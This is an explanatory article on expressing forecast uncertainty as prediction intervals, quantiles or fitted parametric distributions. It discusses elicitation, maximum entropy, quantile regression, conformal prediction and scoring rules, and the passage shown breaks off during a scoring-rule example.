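# Stating forecast uncertainty as intervals or as probability distributions, and what goes wrong when the distribution family is chosen for convenience

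## What an uncertain forecast states

Meteorologists, economists and epidemiologists all produce probabilistic forecasts, which assign probabilities to the values an unknown quantity might take. A point forecast is older and simpler. It gives a single number, with no indication of how far off it may be. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes a sales manager who asks for one target figure for demand. The manager still has to decide how much stock to make, and the single figure doesn't help weigh the risk of unsold inventory against the risk of losing customers.

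A forecaster can express uncertainty as a range with a probability ("90% sure it will be between these two numbers") or as a whole probability curve. The range is quick to give but leaves most of the curve unspecified. Specifying the whole curve is harder because hardly anyone has a separate opinion about every point on it. In practice, people pick a standard shape, such as the bell curve, and adjust it to match the few numbers they do believe. The average, the spread and the chance of an extreme value then depend partly on the forecaster's beliefs and partly on the chosen shape. Statisticians disagree about how much harm this does and what forecasters should provide instead.

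### The terms, on one weather forecast

The National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Decision Support Forecast, Percentile, and Probability Graphics*, a US guide to forecast maps, gives the example of an official forecast low of 34°F, which is still uncertain. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 5% chance that tomorrow's low will be at or below 29°F, a 50% chance that it will be at or below 34°F, and a 95% chance that it will be at or below 39°F (the figures are invented).

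Each belief is one point on the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives, for each value, the probability that the quantity is at or below it. If X is tomorrow's low, the CDF is F(x) = Pr[X ≤ x], and F(29) = 0.05. The CDF rises from 0 to 1 as x increases and never decreases. A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 5% quantile is 29°F, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 34°F. NIST's *Related Distributions*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, calls the function that returns quantiles the "percent point function".

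The bell curve most people picture is a density. A density is high where the CDF climbs steeply. The area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them, though its height is not a probability. In the example, the area between 29 and 39 is 0.90. For counts, which take only whole-number values, a list of probabilities, one for each number, replaces the density.

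A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. Here 29 to 39°F is an equal-tailed 90% prediction interval, with 5% of the probability below it and 5% above. Many other intervals also hold 90%, such as the range from the 2% quantile to the 92% quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, also discuss the shortest interval that reaches the required probability, which sits closer to the peak than the equal-tailed one when the density is lopsided. A reader given only a "90% interval" therefore can't know how the other 10% divides between the two sides. If the interval is labeled equal-tailed, the reader knows that its endpoints are the 5% and 95% quantiles.

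The 90% is the interval's nominal level, the stated probability that it will contain the outcome. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals, and one night is not enough to measure it. If 164 of 200 lows land inside the forecaster's 90% intervals, coverage is 82%. Shortfalls like this are common. Chatfield reports that analysts typically find more than 5% of outcomes outside their 95% intervals. Chatfield also cites the statistician David Draper, who examined ten econometric models for predicting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models' forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price.

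Calibration is broader than coverage. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, whatever form the forecasts take. If a forecaster is calibrated, about half of all lows fall at or below the stated medians, and about one in twenty fall at or below the stated 5% quantiles. Intervals can have perfect coverage without being calibrated in this way. For example, if 90% intervals miss only on nights colder than their lower ends, they still cover 90% of lows, but a gardener worried about cold faces a 10% risk of a night below the interval instead of the stated 5%.

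### Prediction, confidence and credible intervals

The range of 29 to 39°F is about something that will happen tomorrow. Confidence intervals and credible intervals are written the same way, but they are about a parameter, a fixed and unknown number that describes a process, such as the long-run average January low at one weather station.

Suppose the station has records for 100 January nights, with an average of 34°F and a standard deviation of 6°F, and that the nights are independent draws from a normal distribution. A 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 33 to 35°F. A 95% prediction interval for one further night runs from about 22 to 46°F. More records would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point but hardly change the prediction interval, because single nights would still vary even if we knew the average exactly.

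Repeated sampling justifies the confidence interval. If researchers collected many fresh sets of 100 nights and computed an interval from each by the same procedure, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. The theory does not assign that probability to the one interval they have, 33 to 35°F, which either contains the true average or doesn't. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the belief that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, and partly blames the word "confidence", for which "coverage procedure" would be a more accurate substitute. The mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

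A credible interval does have the meaning that most readers want. A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the average itself, updates it using the records, and can then state a 95% probability that the average lies between two limits. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that this requires extra assumptions about which values were plausible to begin with.

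Forecasters have made the terminology more confusing by borrowing terms from one another. Chatfield notes that Granger and Newbold (1986) used "confidence interval" for a range around a future value, and prefers "prediction interval" partly to avoid the confusion.

### Families of curves

A distribution family, such as the normal, is a set of probability curves that share one mathematical form and differ only in the values of a few parameters. Choosing a family and its parameter values gives a parametric distribution. A reference chart from the US university William & Mary groups parameters by their effect on the curve. A location parameter moves it left or right, a scale parameter stretches or squeezes it, and a shape parameter changes its form.

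The normal family has a location (the mean, μ) and a scale (the standard deviation, σ) and no shape parameter, so every normal curve is the same bell after some sliding and stretching. Two quantiles are therefore enough to fix it. In any normal curve 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, and another 5% lies more than 1.645 above it. For the weather forecast this gives

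29 = μ − 1.645σ and 39 = μ + 1.645σ.

Adding the equations gives μ = 34, and subtracting them gives σ = 10/3.29, or about 3.04. These two values determine the rest of the distribution, including a chance of about 26% of a freeze, meaning a low at or below 32°F. The 26% comes from the choice of the normal family, because the forecaster gave no probability for 32°F. The two quantiles alone allow any chance of a freeze from 5% to 95%, and adding the median of 34°F narrows that range only to 5% to 50%.

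As Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) explain in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, a finite set of quantiles fits infinitely many distributions, but within a family that has d parameters, d well-chosen quantiles can determine the parameters, at least among neighbouring values. The choice of quantiles matters because some leave a parameter undetermined, as the median alone does with the spread of a normal distribution. The Student-t family, which is bell-shaped with an extra parameter for how heavy its tails are, needs at least three quantiles, some of them far from the middle.

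Four families come up constantly in forecasting.

- **Normal.** It allows every number, negative ones included, and arises when many independent influences add up with none of them dominant. Its tails are thin. *Common Probability Distributions*, a chapter of forecasting course notes, warns that a normal curve for women's heights rules out anyone above 6 feet 8 inches, though women that tall exist.
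- **Lognormal.** It allows only positive numbers, and a quantity is lognormal when its logarithm is normal. It suits influences that multiply, as in a company's growth, where a bad year costs a small firm one employee and a large firm hundreds.
- **Gamma.** It also allows only positive numbers. It has a shape and a scale parameter, and depending on the shape its density either falls away steadily from zero or rises to a hump with a longer right side.
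- **Poisson.** It allows only 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it describes counts of events that are each individually rare, such as the week's newspaper headlines containing a particular word. Its single parameter is both its mean and its variance (the square of the standard deviation), so a forecaster can't in general make it match two quantiles at once.

### The running example

Suppose a forecaster states only a 90% equal-tailed interval of 10 to 100 for a quantity that cannot be negative.

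The forecaster has fixed two points on the CDF, F(10) = 0.05 and F(100) = 0.95, and the bound at zero rules out negative values. Between 10 and 100 the curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. Nearly all of the middle 90% could sit just above 10, just below 100, or in two clumps with a gap between them. The lowest 5% could lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The highest 5% could lie just past 100 or in the millions, because the forecaster gave no upper limit.

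Infinitely many CDFs equal 0.05 at 10 and 0.95 at 100. Averaging any two different ones, F and G, with weights w and 1 − w gives another, because the average at 10 is 0.05w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.05, and the average at 100 is likewise 0.95. Every weight between 0 and 1 gives a different curve that agrees with everything the forecaster stated. One lognormal, one gamma and one normal curve also pass through both points, though the normal gives some probability to values below zero.

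### The formats in use

Forecasting projects collect forecasts in several formats. The table shows the weather forecast in each, using the normal curve above where a format requires more than the forecaster's own numbers.

| Format | Tomorrow's low | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Single interval | 29 to 39°F, 90%, equal-tailed | Everything except two points of the CDF |
| Set of quantiles | 5%: 29; 25%: 32; 50%: 34; 75%: 36; 95%: 39 | The curve between the quantiles and beyond the outermost ones |
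| Bins with probabilities | Below 30: 9%; 30 to 34: 41%; 34 to 38: 41%; above 38: 9% | Where the value falls inside a bin |
| Parametric curve | Normal, mean 34, standard deviation 3.04 | Nothing |
| Random samples | 33.1, 36.0, 30.8 and perhaps thousands more | Events too rare to turn up in the sample |

Projects have chosen among these formats partly for practical reasons. In the early years of its influenza forecasting contest, the US Centers for Disease Control asked teams for bins, and a single forecast could need 131 of them to cover the range from 0% to 13%. Bins work when the organisers know the plausible range in advance, but in early 2020 they didn't. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered pandemic forecasts from dozens of academic teams, was short of time and faced a very wide range of possible outcomes, so it asked for quantiles instead, 23 of them for most short-term forecasts.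 *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023) compares the formats and points out that such a forecast carries no information below its 1% quantile or above its 99% quantile. A parametric curve takes three or four entries to store and has a value everywhere, but it restricts teams to the shapes that standard software offers.

Converting between forecast formats is easy in only one direction. *The Zoltar forecast archive* (2020), which describes a shared store for forecasts from many fields, explains that a named distribution can be converted without ambiguity into samples, bins or quantiles, and that samples can be converted into bins or quantiles. Converting quantiles back to a named distribution requires choosing a family. Samples can also record how several quantities vary together, such as tonight's low temperature and tomorrow's.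 The other formats, as projects normally use them, describe one quantity at a time.

Automated forecasting has not settled on a single format either. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, large models trained on many data series and then applied to new ones, and found that two-thirds produced only point or parametric forecasts.

### Three positions

People disagree about what a forecaster should do with the parts of the curve they have no opinion about. Some would fill them in with a parametric family, because one short formula can then be used to answer every question consistently, and a sensible family can reflect real knowledge about how the quantity arises. Others would have forecasters state only the intervals or quantiles they have actually judged. Still others would keep calculating without a named family, using either a flexible curve or a probability box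 (p-box), a pair of lower and upper bounds on the CDF that represents every distribution between them.

Which of these is best depends on several things. One is how much the mean, the standard deviation and the chance of an extreme value change when a forecaster swaps one family for another that fits the same interval. Another is what "90%" still means after the forecaster has fitted a curve. A convenient family may also badly handle quantities that cannot be negative, quantities that must be whole numbers, and sets of quantities that must add up. Finally, the people and models making the forecasts may be more accurate with some forms than with others.

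## The case for a parametric distribution

A forecaster rarely knows in advance what people will want from a forecast. Suppose the quantity in the running example, with its 90% equal-tailed interval of 10 to 100, is next month's demand for a product. The finance team needs the average demand, the warehouse manager needs the chance that demand will exceed the storage capacity of 60 units, and the buyer needs to know how many units to order. The interval alone doesn't determine any of these. If the forecaster also assumes that demand is lognormal, all three can be calculated. The logarithm of demand then has mean 3.45 and standard deviation 0.70, so average demand is about 40 and the chance of exceeding 60 is about 18%.

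To find the best order size, suppose each unit costs $3, sells for $12 and is worthless if unsold. One more unit earns $9 if it sells and loses $3 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering when the chance of selling it is above 25%. The best order is therefore the 75% quantile of demand, about 51 units. If the price changes, the buyer needs a different quantile and can read it off the same curve without going back to the forecaster.

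*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) treats the full distribution as the forecast, and any single number taken from it as a decision that depends on how errors are penalized. In a simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), one forecaster of a volatile asset price knows the process behind it and reports the true mean every day, while another always reports 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second forecaster has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the mean is not the best number to report under absolute error. A forecaster who has the whole distribution can find the best number for each kind of error. For absolute error it is the median, which here is 0.455 times the mean, and reporting it cuts the average error to 0.86. For error as a share of the forecast, the best number from the same distribution is 2.366 times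 the mean, or about five times the median.

Any full curve would do for these purposes, whether or not it belongs to a named family. With a named family, though, the forecaster supplies only two or three numbers, and formulas give the rest of the curve. The family can also make further calculation easy. For example, the sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, and its mean and variance are the sums of theirs. Adding their 95% quantiles, by contrast, doesn't give the 95% quantile of the total.

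A parametric distribution also has a statistical advantage when its parameters are estimated from data. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that if the family is right, the estimates approach the best precision theory allows as the data grow, but a wrong family biases the estimates and the intervals lose their coverage guarantee. They doubt that a general-purpose model, built to forecast any series, can justify using one family for everything. Someone forecasting a single familiar quantity has more grounds for choosing a family.

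### Refsgaard's normal predictions

In the blog post *Use Normal Predictions*, Jan Christian Refsgaard addresses people who write down perhaps twenty predictions a year, nearly all of them probabilities for yes/no questions. Refsgaard wants them to state a normal distribution instead, written N(mean, standard deviation).

The polls suggested a mean of 54% for Joe Biden's share of the popular vote in the 2020 US election. Refsgaard chose the standard deviation by checking what several values implied. A standard deviation of 2 points implied a 97.5% chance that Biden would get more than half the vote, which seemed too high, while 4 points implied 84%, which seemed too low. Refsgaard settled on N(54, 3), and Biden got 52%. Another forecast, made early in the pandemic, put Danish COVID deaths by the start of 2022 at N(15,000, 5,000), but the actual number was 3,200.

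To compare two such different misses, Refsgaard divides each by its own standard deviation, which gives a z-score:

(52 − 54) / 3 = −0.67 and (3,200 − 15,000) / 5,000 = −2.36.

If the forecaster's normal distributions are right, z-scores behave like draws from N(0, 1), and their squares average 1 in the long run. Here the root of the average square is

√((0.67² + 2.36²) / 2) = √((0.44 + 5.57) / 2) = 1.73.

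Refsgaard concludes that future intervals should be 73% wider. A factor below 1 would have been a reason to narrow them.

A yes/no forecast gives a forecaster much less to learn from than a full distribution. N(54, 3), N(50.67, 0.5) and N(58, 6) all imply a 91% chance that Biden wins the popular vote. Biden won, so a forecaster who had written only "91%" would count the prediction as correct. But his 52% share was 0.67 standard deviations below the mean of N(54, 3), one below the mean of N(58, 6), and 2.7 above the mean of N(50.67, 0.5). A forecaster who gave N(50.67, 0.5) was far too sure of a narrow result and would never find that out from the win alone. Very confident yes/no forecasts are especially hard to check, since a forecaster needs hundreds of 99% predictions before the misses are informative, whereas a single result gives usable evidence about a narrow normal.

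In the comments, SimonM, who uses the forecasting site Metaculus, thought it absurd to derive a correction of 1.73 from two outcomes. The COVID miss showed that something was wrong, but the error could have been in the mean rather than the width. SimonM also doubted that errors about an election and errors about a pandemic have enough in common to pool. Other commenters objected to the normal curve. One guessed a 1 to 5% chance that Biden would die before the election, which could have left his vote share near zero, a result that N(54, 3) makes practically impossible. Metaculus uses a logistic distribution by default, partly because its tails are somewhat heavier.

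Refsgaard accepted most of this. He agreed that the uncertainty around 1.73 was "obviously huge", and he saw the normal distribution as a starting point for people who had never stated a distribution before, some of whom might move on to better ones. He argued that beginners whose intervals are too narrow by a factor of nearly two get the whole curve wrong, and can worry about the tails later.

SimonM is right about the arithmetic. Even if the errors are normal, a 90% confidence interval for the true factor runs from 1.0 to 7.7, and the COVID forecast alone accounts for 93% of the sum of squares. Twenty forecasts with the same result would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 2.4, so a forecaster could learn something from a year of predictions. But Refsgaard's reply applies only to the middle of the distribution. It doesn't help someone who wants the probability of an extreme outcome,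 and Refsgaard's own Bitcoin forecast gave some probability to a negative price.

### Fitting a curve to an expert's judgements

Refsgaard picked a curve and then checked what it implied. In elicitation, the process of asking a person for probability judgements and putting them in a usable form, statisticians usually ask for a few points on the CDF first and then fit a curve to them.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, is a widely used set of instructions and software for eliciting probability distributions from experts. As O'Hagan (2019) describes it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, each expert first writes down a plausible range. To test it, the facilitator asks the expert to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside. If that would be believable, the range is too narrow. The expert then gives a median, followed by the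 quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles). Starting with the extremes makes people think about the full range of possibilities before they settle on a middle value. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes asking an expert for the 5% and 95% quantiles instead, because experts can find moderate quantiles harder to judge, although calibration tends to get worse further into the tails.

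Next comes the fit. If the expert has given probabilities p₁, p₂, … of being at or below the values x₁, x₂, …, the software searches for the parameters θ that minimise

[F(x₁; θ) − p₁]² + [F(x₂; θ) − p₂]² + …

where F is the CDF of the chosen family. The sum measures how far the curve is from the stated points. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, reports that practice has largely settled on this method. Two stated points usually allow a two-parameter family to fit exactly, so they can't reveal that the family is a poor choice. With three points some gap normally remains, and its size is a rough check on the family.

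The SHELF overview works through an example about a candidate's share of the vote. Two experts agree on a 25% chance that the share will be at most 25%, a 50% chance of at most 30%, and a 75% chance of at most 40%. The best-fitting normal and beta curves (the beta is for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit) match these judgements as follows.

| Share of the vote | Stated probability | Normal | Beta |
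|---|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.283 |
| 30% or less | 0.50 | 0.451 | 0.456 |
| 40% or less | 0.75 | 0.772 | 0.770 |

The software fits up to ten families and picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, but that isn't always a good reason to prefer a family. SHELF's manual page *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* warns that with only three judgements, the best-fitting family is likely to be the skew-normal, an asymmetric version of the normal, simply because it has a third parameter. In the voting example, the overview suggests that the beta would probably be adequate, since vote shares have to lie between 0 and 100%.

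The expert then sees what the curve implies about values nobody asked about. The fitted beta has a 95% quantile of 51.2%, so the facilitator can ask whether a 5% chance of a share above 51.2% sounds right. If it doesn't, the expert revises a judgement or the facilitator tries another family. In a workshop that O'Hagan ran in 2014, five experts forecast the change by 2035 in the rate of long-term illness among people in the UK aged 85 and over. They rejected a Student-t curve because its symmetry didn't match their lopsided beliefs. They accepted a lognormal shifted to start at −2%, after O'Hagan pointed out that it ruled out any fall of more than 2%. They knew this was not strictly realistic but thought a larger fall was unlikely enough to ignore.

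This is the best answer to the complaint that a convenient family attributes beliefs to the forecaster that they never stated, because the forecaster has seen the fitted distribution and agreed to it. But that agreement is only as good as the expert's ability to tell one curve from another, which Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, shows can be poor. Gosling imagines an expert whose beliefs really are normal and who states five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. If each probability might be off by 2.5 percentage points and each value by a twentieth of a standard deviation, almost any symmetric curve with one peak still fits. That includes the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Gosling recommends feedback, but accepts that it can't make an expert's judgements more precise than they are.

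### When the family reflects how the quantity arises

Knowing something about the process behind a quantity is a better reason to choose a distribution family than a close fit to three points.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small effects is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each effect, provided the effects are independent with finite variances and none is large compared with the total. The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose a firm makes 100 deliveries and the delay on each has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the delays are independent, the total delay has a standard deviation of 50 minutes. If every pair of delays has a correlation of 0.2 because all the vans drive through the same weather, the standard deviation is 228 minutes, and the shape of the total's distribution depends mostly on the weather. Polls that share a method can also miss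 in the same direction, so averaging more of them doesn't necessarily help. The normal approximation also tends to be worst in the tails, where it would be used to estimate the chance of an extreme.

The same theorem supports the lognormal for products of many independent factors, because logarithms turn products into sums. The lognormal doesn't fit a firm that might go bankrupt, because a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. One of Refsgaard's commenters suggested the logarithmic scale for epidemics, where a few days' difference in people's behaviour can double the number of deaths. It wouldn't have fixed the Danish forecast. On a lognormal with a median of 15,000 and a 68% chance of landing within a factor of two, 3,200 is still 2.2 standard deviations below the median.

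The Poisson distribution suits counts of events that happen independently and at a known rate. Infections aren't independent, since each one can cause others. Uncertainty about the rate is often a bigger problem. If a forecaster expects 100 events and is certain of the rate, the standard deviation of the count is 10. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate has a standard deviation of 30, the total standard deviation is √(100 + 900), or about 32. The Poisson describes how the count varies once the rate is known, so it omits the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate. The same omission can occur with any of these families, because a theorem about how a process behaves doesn't determine the shape of a person's uncertainty about its parameters.

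Extremes have a theory of their own. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow the generalised Pareto family:

Pr[X − u > y, given X > u] = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/β), and a negative ξ means that the quantity has an upper limit. Perez-Diaz and colleagues mention the family as a way to extend a forecast beyond its outermost quantile. The threshold must be high enough for the approximation to hold, yet low enough to leave data above it for estimating ξ. With β = 10, the chance that an excess is larger than 50 is 0.7% if ξ is 0 and 8% if ξ is 0.5. A forecaster who has stated only a 90% interval has given no information about ξ.

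### Maximum entropy

Often nobody knows the mechanism. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a rule for such cases in the 1950s. Among all the distributions that agree with what is known, choose the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx,

where f is the density. Entropy measures how spread out the probability is, so the rule is meant to avoid adding information that the forecaster doesn't have. If only the lowest and highest possible values are known, it leads to a uniform distribution, with the same density everywhere between them. For a non-negative quantity with a known mean it leads to the exponential, which falls away steadily from zero. If the mean and standard deviation are known and the quantity can take any value, it leads to the normal.

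Forecasters mostly state quantiles, and the maximum-entropy rule does not give a normal distribution from quantiles, so it usually can't replace the argument that small effects add up. In the running example it gives no distribution at all, because the top 5% can spread over an ever wider range above 100 and the entropy keeps growing without reaching a maximum. If the forecaster adds a cap of 1,000, the rule spreads 5% evenly from 0 to 10, 90% evenly from 10 to 100, and 5% evenly from 100 to 1,000. Few people would believe in a density that changes abruptly at exactly the values they happened to state. Its mean is 77, almost twice the lognormal's 40, and a higher cap would raise it further.

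A deeper problem is that maximum entropy can give the same event different probabilities when a quantity has more than one natural scale. If a forecaster knows only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 centimetres, maximum entropy makes the side length uniform over that range, so the probability of a side below 2 centimetres is 50%. But the cubes' volumes lie between 1 and 27 cubic centimetres, and a forecaster who starts from volume will make that uniform instead. A side below 2 centimetres means a volume below 8 cubic centimetres, which now has a probability of (8 − 1) / (27 − 1), or about 27%. Starting from the area of a face gives 37.5%, even though the forecaster has the same information in every case.

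The answers differ because the entropy of a density depends on the scale used to measure the quantity. A defender of the rule can fix the scale in advance, for instance by requiring that side and volume give the same answer. A density proportional to 1/x does this, and gives a chance of ln 2 / ln 3, about 63%, for both side and volume. This is consistent, but it requires a further assumption from the forecaster. Someone who knew that the workers set the side of each cube with a dial would have a reason to work with sides, but that would again be an argument from mechanism.

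### Practice in clinical trials

Clinical trials show how people choose distribution families when the choice can matter. Some trials combine their data with a distribution representing doctors' prior beliefs about the treatment, and in a small trial those beliefs can strongly influence the conclusion. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications from 1996 to 2024 that used or proposed ways of eliciting such beliefs about a treatment's effect, or about how far data from other patients apply.

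Only 8 of the 41 avoided a parametric form. Over half used some version of SHELF, which recommends comparing several families, but just one publication reported a comparison. Unless the family had been fixed beforehand, very few explained how they had fitted the curve. Where the family fitted badly, the researchers often appear to have kept it for mathematical convenience. Some may have tried alternatives without reporting them, and the review doesn't estimate how much a different family would have changed any trial's result. Still, there is little sign of the careful matching and revising that best justifies a parametric distribution.

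The review also found that, even before a distribution is fitted, experts commonly feel that a symmetric one is "required", because their statistical training has shown them many normal curves. Feedback is a weak safeguard, since an expert who thinks symmetry is required won't object to a symmetric curve. Fourteen of the 41 publications concerned rare diseases, where trials have few patients whose results could outweigh a badly chosen distribution.

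## The case for intervals and quantiles, and how they are scored

One argument for intervals and quantiles is that a forecast should contain only numbers that someone has judged or learned from data. A forecaster who has no opinion about most of the distribution can leave it unspecified. In the running example, the forecaster would state only the interval from 10 to 100, so nobody could mistake a property of the lognormal family for something the forecaster believed.

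The warehouse manager can't work out from the interval how likely demand is to exceed 60 units. A supporter of intervals and quantiles would tell the manager to ask the forecaster for that probability, because the answer would then come from someone who had thought about it. But forecasters also need ways to produce quantiles without choosing a distribution family, and ways to score them once the outcome is known.

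### Changing the scale

Quantiles can be converted directly to a new scale of measurement. In the running example, the quantity is at or below 100 exactly when its base-10 logarithm is at or below 2, so both events have a probability of 95%. The log of the 95% quantile is therefore the 95% quantile of the log, and the interval of 10 to 100 becomes an equal-tailed interval of 1 to 2. The same holds for any increasing transformation, because it preserves the order of values. A decreasing transformation, such as converting hours per job into jobs per hour, swaps the interval's two ends.

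Means usually don't carry over from one scale to another. A quantity that is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 has a mean of 505. Its base-10 logarithm is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and has a mean of 2, which corresponds to 100. To convert a mean, a forecaster generally needs the whole distribution.

This property avoids the problem maximum entropy had with the factory's cubes, where starting from side length or from volume led to different probabilities. If the 95% quantile of the side is 2.8 centimetres, the 95% quantile of the volume is 2.8³, or about 22 cubic centimetres, and a forecaster who starts from the volume quantile and takes its cube root gets 2.8 again.

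Shortest intervals, by contrast, can change with the scale. On a log scale, the lognormal from the running example is a symmetric bell curve, so its shortest 90% interval is also its equal-tailed one, which converts back to 10 to 100. On the original scale, its shortest 90% interval runs from about 5 to 79.

### Quantile regression

An analyst with past data can estimate a quantile directly, without assuming a distribution family. The method relies on the pinball loss, which charges different rates for being too low and too high. For a stated quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, the loss is

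τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

At τ = 0.95, the pinball loss is 9.5 for an outcome 10 units above the stated quantile and 0.5 for one 10 units below it. The buyer in the earlier demand example lost $9 per unit short and $3 per unsold unit, which is 12 times the pinball loss at τ = 0.75, so the best order was the 75% quantile.

To see why the true quantile minimises the expected loss, suppose the forecaster raises q slightly. The loss grows at a rate of 1 − τ if the outcome is below q, which has probability F(q), and shrinks at a rate of τ if the outcome is above. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

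(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

Raising q lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ, so the minimum is where F(q) = τ. This holds for a distribution of any shape.

Quantile regression estimates quantiles from past data. An analyst forecasting electricity demand might write its 95% quantile as a + b × temperature, then find the a and b that give the smallest total pinball loss over past days. Repeating the search with τ = 0.05 gives the lower end of a 90% interval. The two lines can have different slopes, so the interval can widen on hot days, and it doesn't have to be symmetric around the median.

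The analyst has still assumed that each quantile follows a straight line. Lines fitted separately can also cross, which puts the 5% quantile above the 95% quantile at some temperatures. And extreme quantiles depend on few observations. With 200 past days, only about ten lie above the 95% line and about two above the 99% line.

How much an analyst can learn without assuming a distribution family depends on the amount of data. In *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, Krüger and Plett (2024) built intervals around official forecasts of German GDP growth, which are usually single numbers, by modelling the quantiles of past forecast errors. They had 1,307 errors from 1991 to 2022, but the forecasts had 525 different lead times, measured to the end of the year being forecast, so there were only about 2.5 errors for each. They therefore pooled errors from similar lead times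 and assumed that uncertainty grows with lead time and eventually levels off.

Krüger and Plett's results suggest that a forecaster who in mid-September predicts 2.1% growth this year and 1.7% next year should have 80% intervals of about 1.75 to 2.45% and −0.3 to 3.7%. The second is more than five times as wide, a difference that the point forecasts don't show. They tried a normal curve, a method that assumed only symmetry, and one that assumed almost nothing about shape. The first two, though simple, performed well, with coverage close to the nominal level. Errors for the same year tend to reflect the same surprises, so the sample of 1,307 errors from 32 years contains much less information than 1,307 independent errors would. In a sample like this, a restrictive assumption may do less harm than the noise in a flexible estimate.

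### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on new cases, which quantile regression does not. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method needs no assumptions about the forecasting model and only minimal ones about the data. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Divide the past cases into two groups at random, and fit any forecasting model to one group.
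2. Use the model to predict each of the n cases in the other group, called the calibration group, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α, take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Predict the new case, then add and subtract that error.

With 99 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 and the model predicts 40 for the new case, the interval is 28 to 52.

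The guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no two errors are equal, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its larger errors make the intervals wider.

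Independent draws from one unchanging process are exchangeable, but exchangeability fails when a series has a trend or when a calm decade precedes a crisis. Intervals calibrated on the calm decade can then miss far too often. The method also needs at least nine cases for a 90% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so the only interval with the guarantee is infinitely wide.

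Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose a delivery firm's intervals cover 97.5% of outcomes on ordinary days, which make up 80% of the year, and 60% on stormy days. Overall coverage is the promised 90% (0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60%), but a customer who reads "90%" on a stormy morning has a 40% chance of a delivery time outside the interval. Better models and calibration methods can reduce such differences. However, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts proofs that guaranteed coverage under each particular set of conditions is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions, unless the intervals may be infinitely wide.

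The simple version also doesn't control how many misses fall above the interval and how many below, because it ignores whether each error was positive or negative. A forecaster who needs equal tails can calibrate each end separately, allowing 5% of outcomes to fall above the interval and 5% below. Another variant, conformalized quantile regression, starts with two fitted quantile lines and moves them outwards or inwards by an amount learned from the calibration cases. This keeps the guarantee and lets the interval's width vary with the conditions.

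### Proper scores

Coverage alone is a bad way to score intervals. A forecaster could state an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and a single point the tenth time, and get 90% coverage with no knowledge of the subject. A scoring rule scores each forecast against its outcome, and we can compare forecasters by their average scores. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It is *strictly* proper if any other statement has a worse expected score.

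Lower is better for the pinball loss and the interval scores below, but this convention isn't universal. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the most influential paper on scoring rules treats higher scores as better, while most recent work treats lower ones as better.

That influential paper began as a technical report, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which includes a case where improper rules gave absurd results. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely. The root-mean-square error of their average was 3.30 millibars, while the comparable measure of their spread was only 2.13. They centred a normal curve on the average of the five runs, set its standard deviation to a multiple of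 the runs' standard deviation, and looked for the multiple with the best average score.

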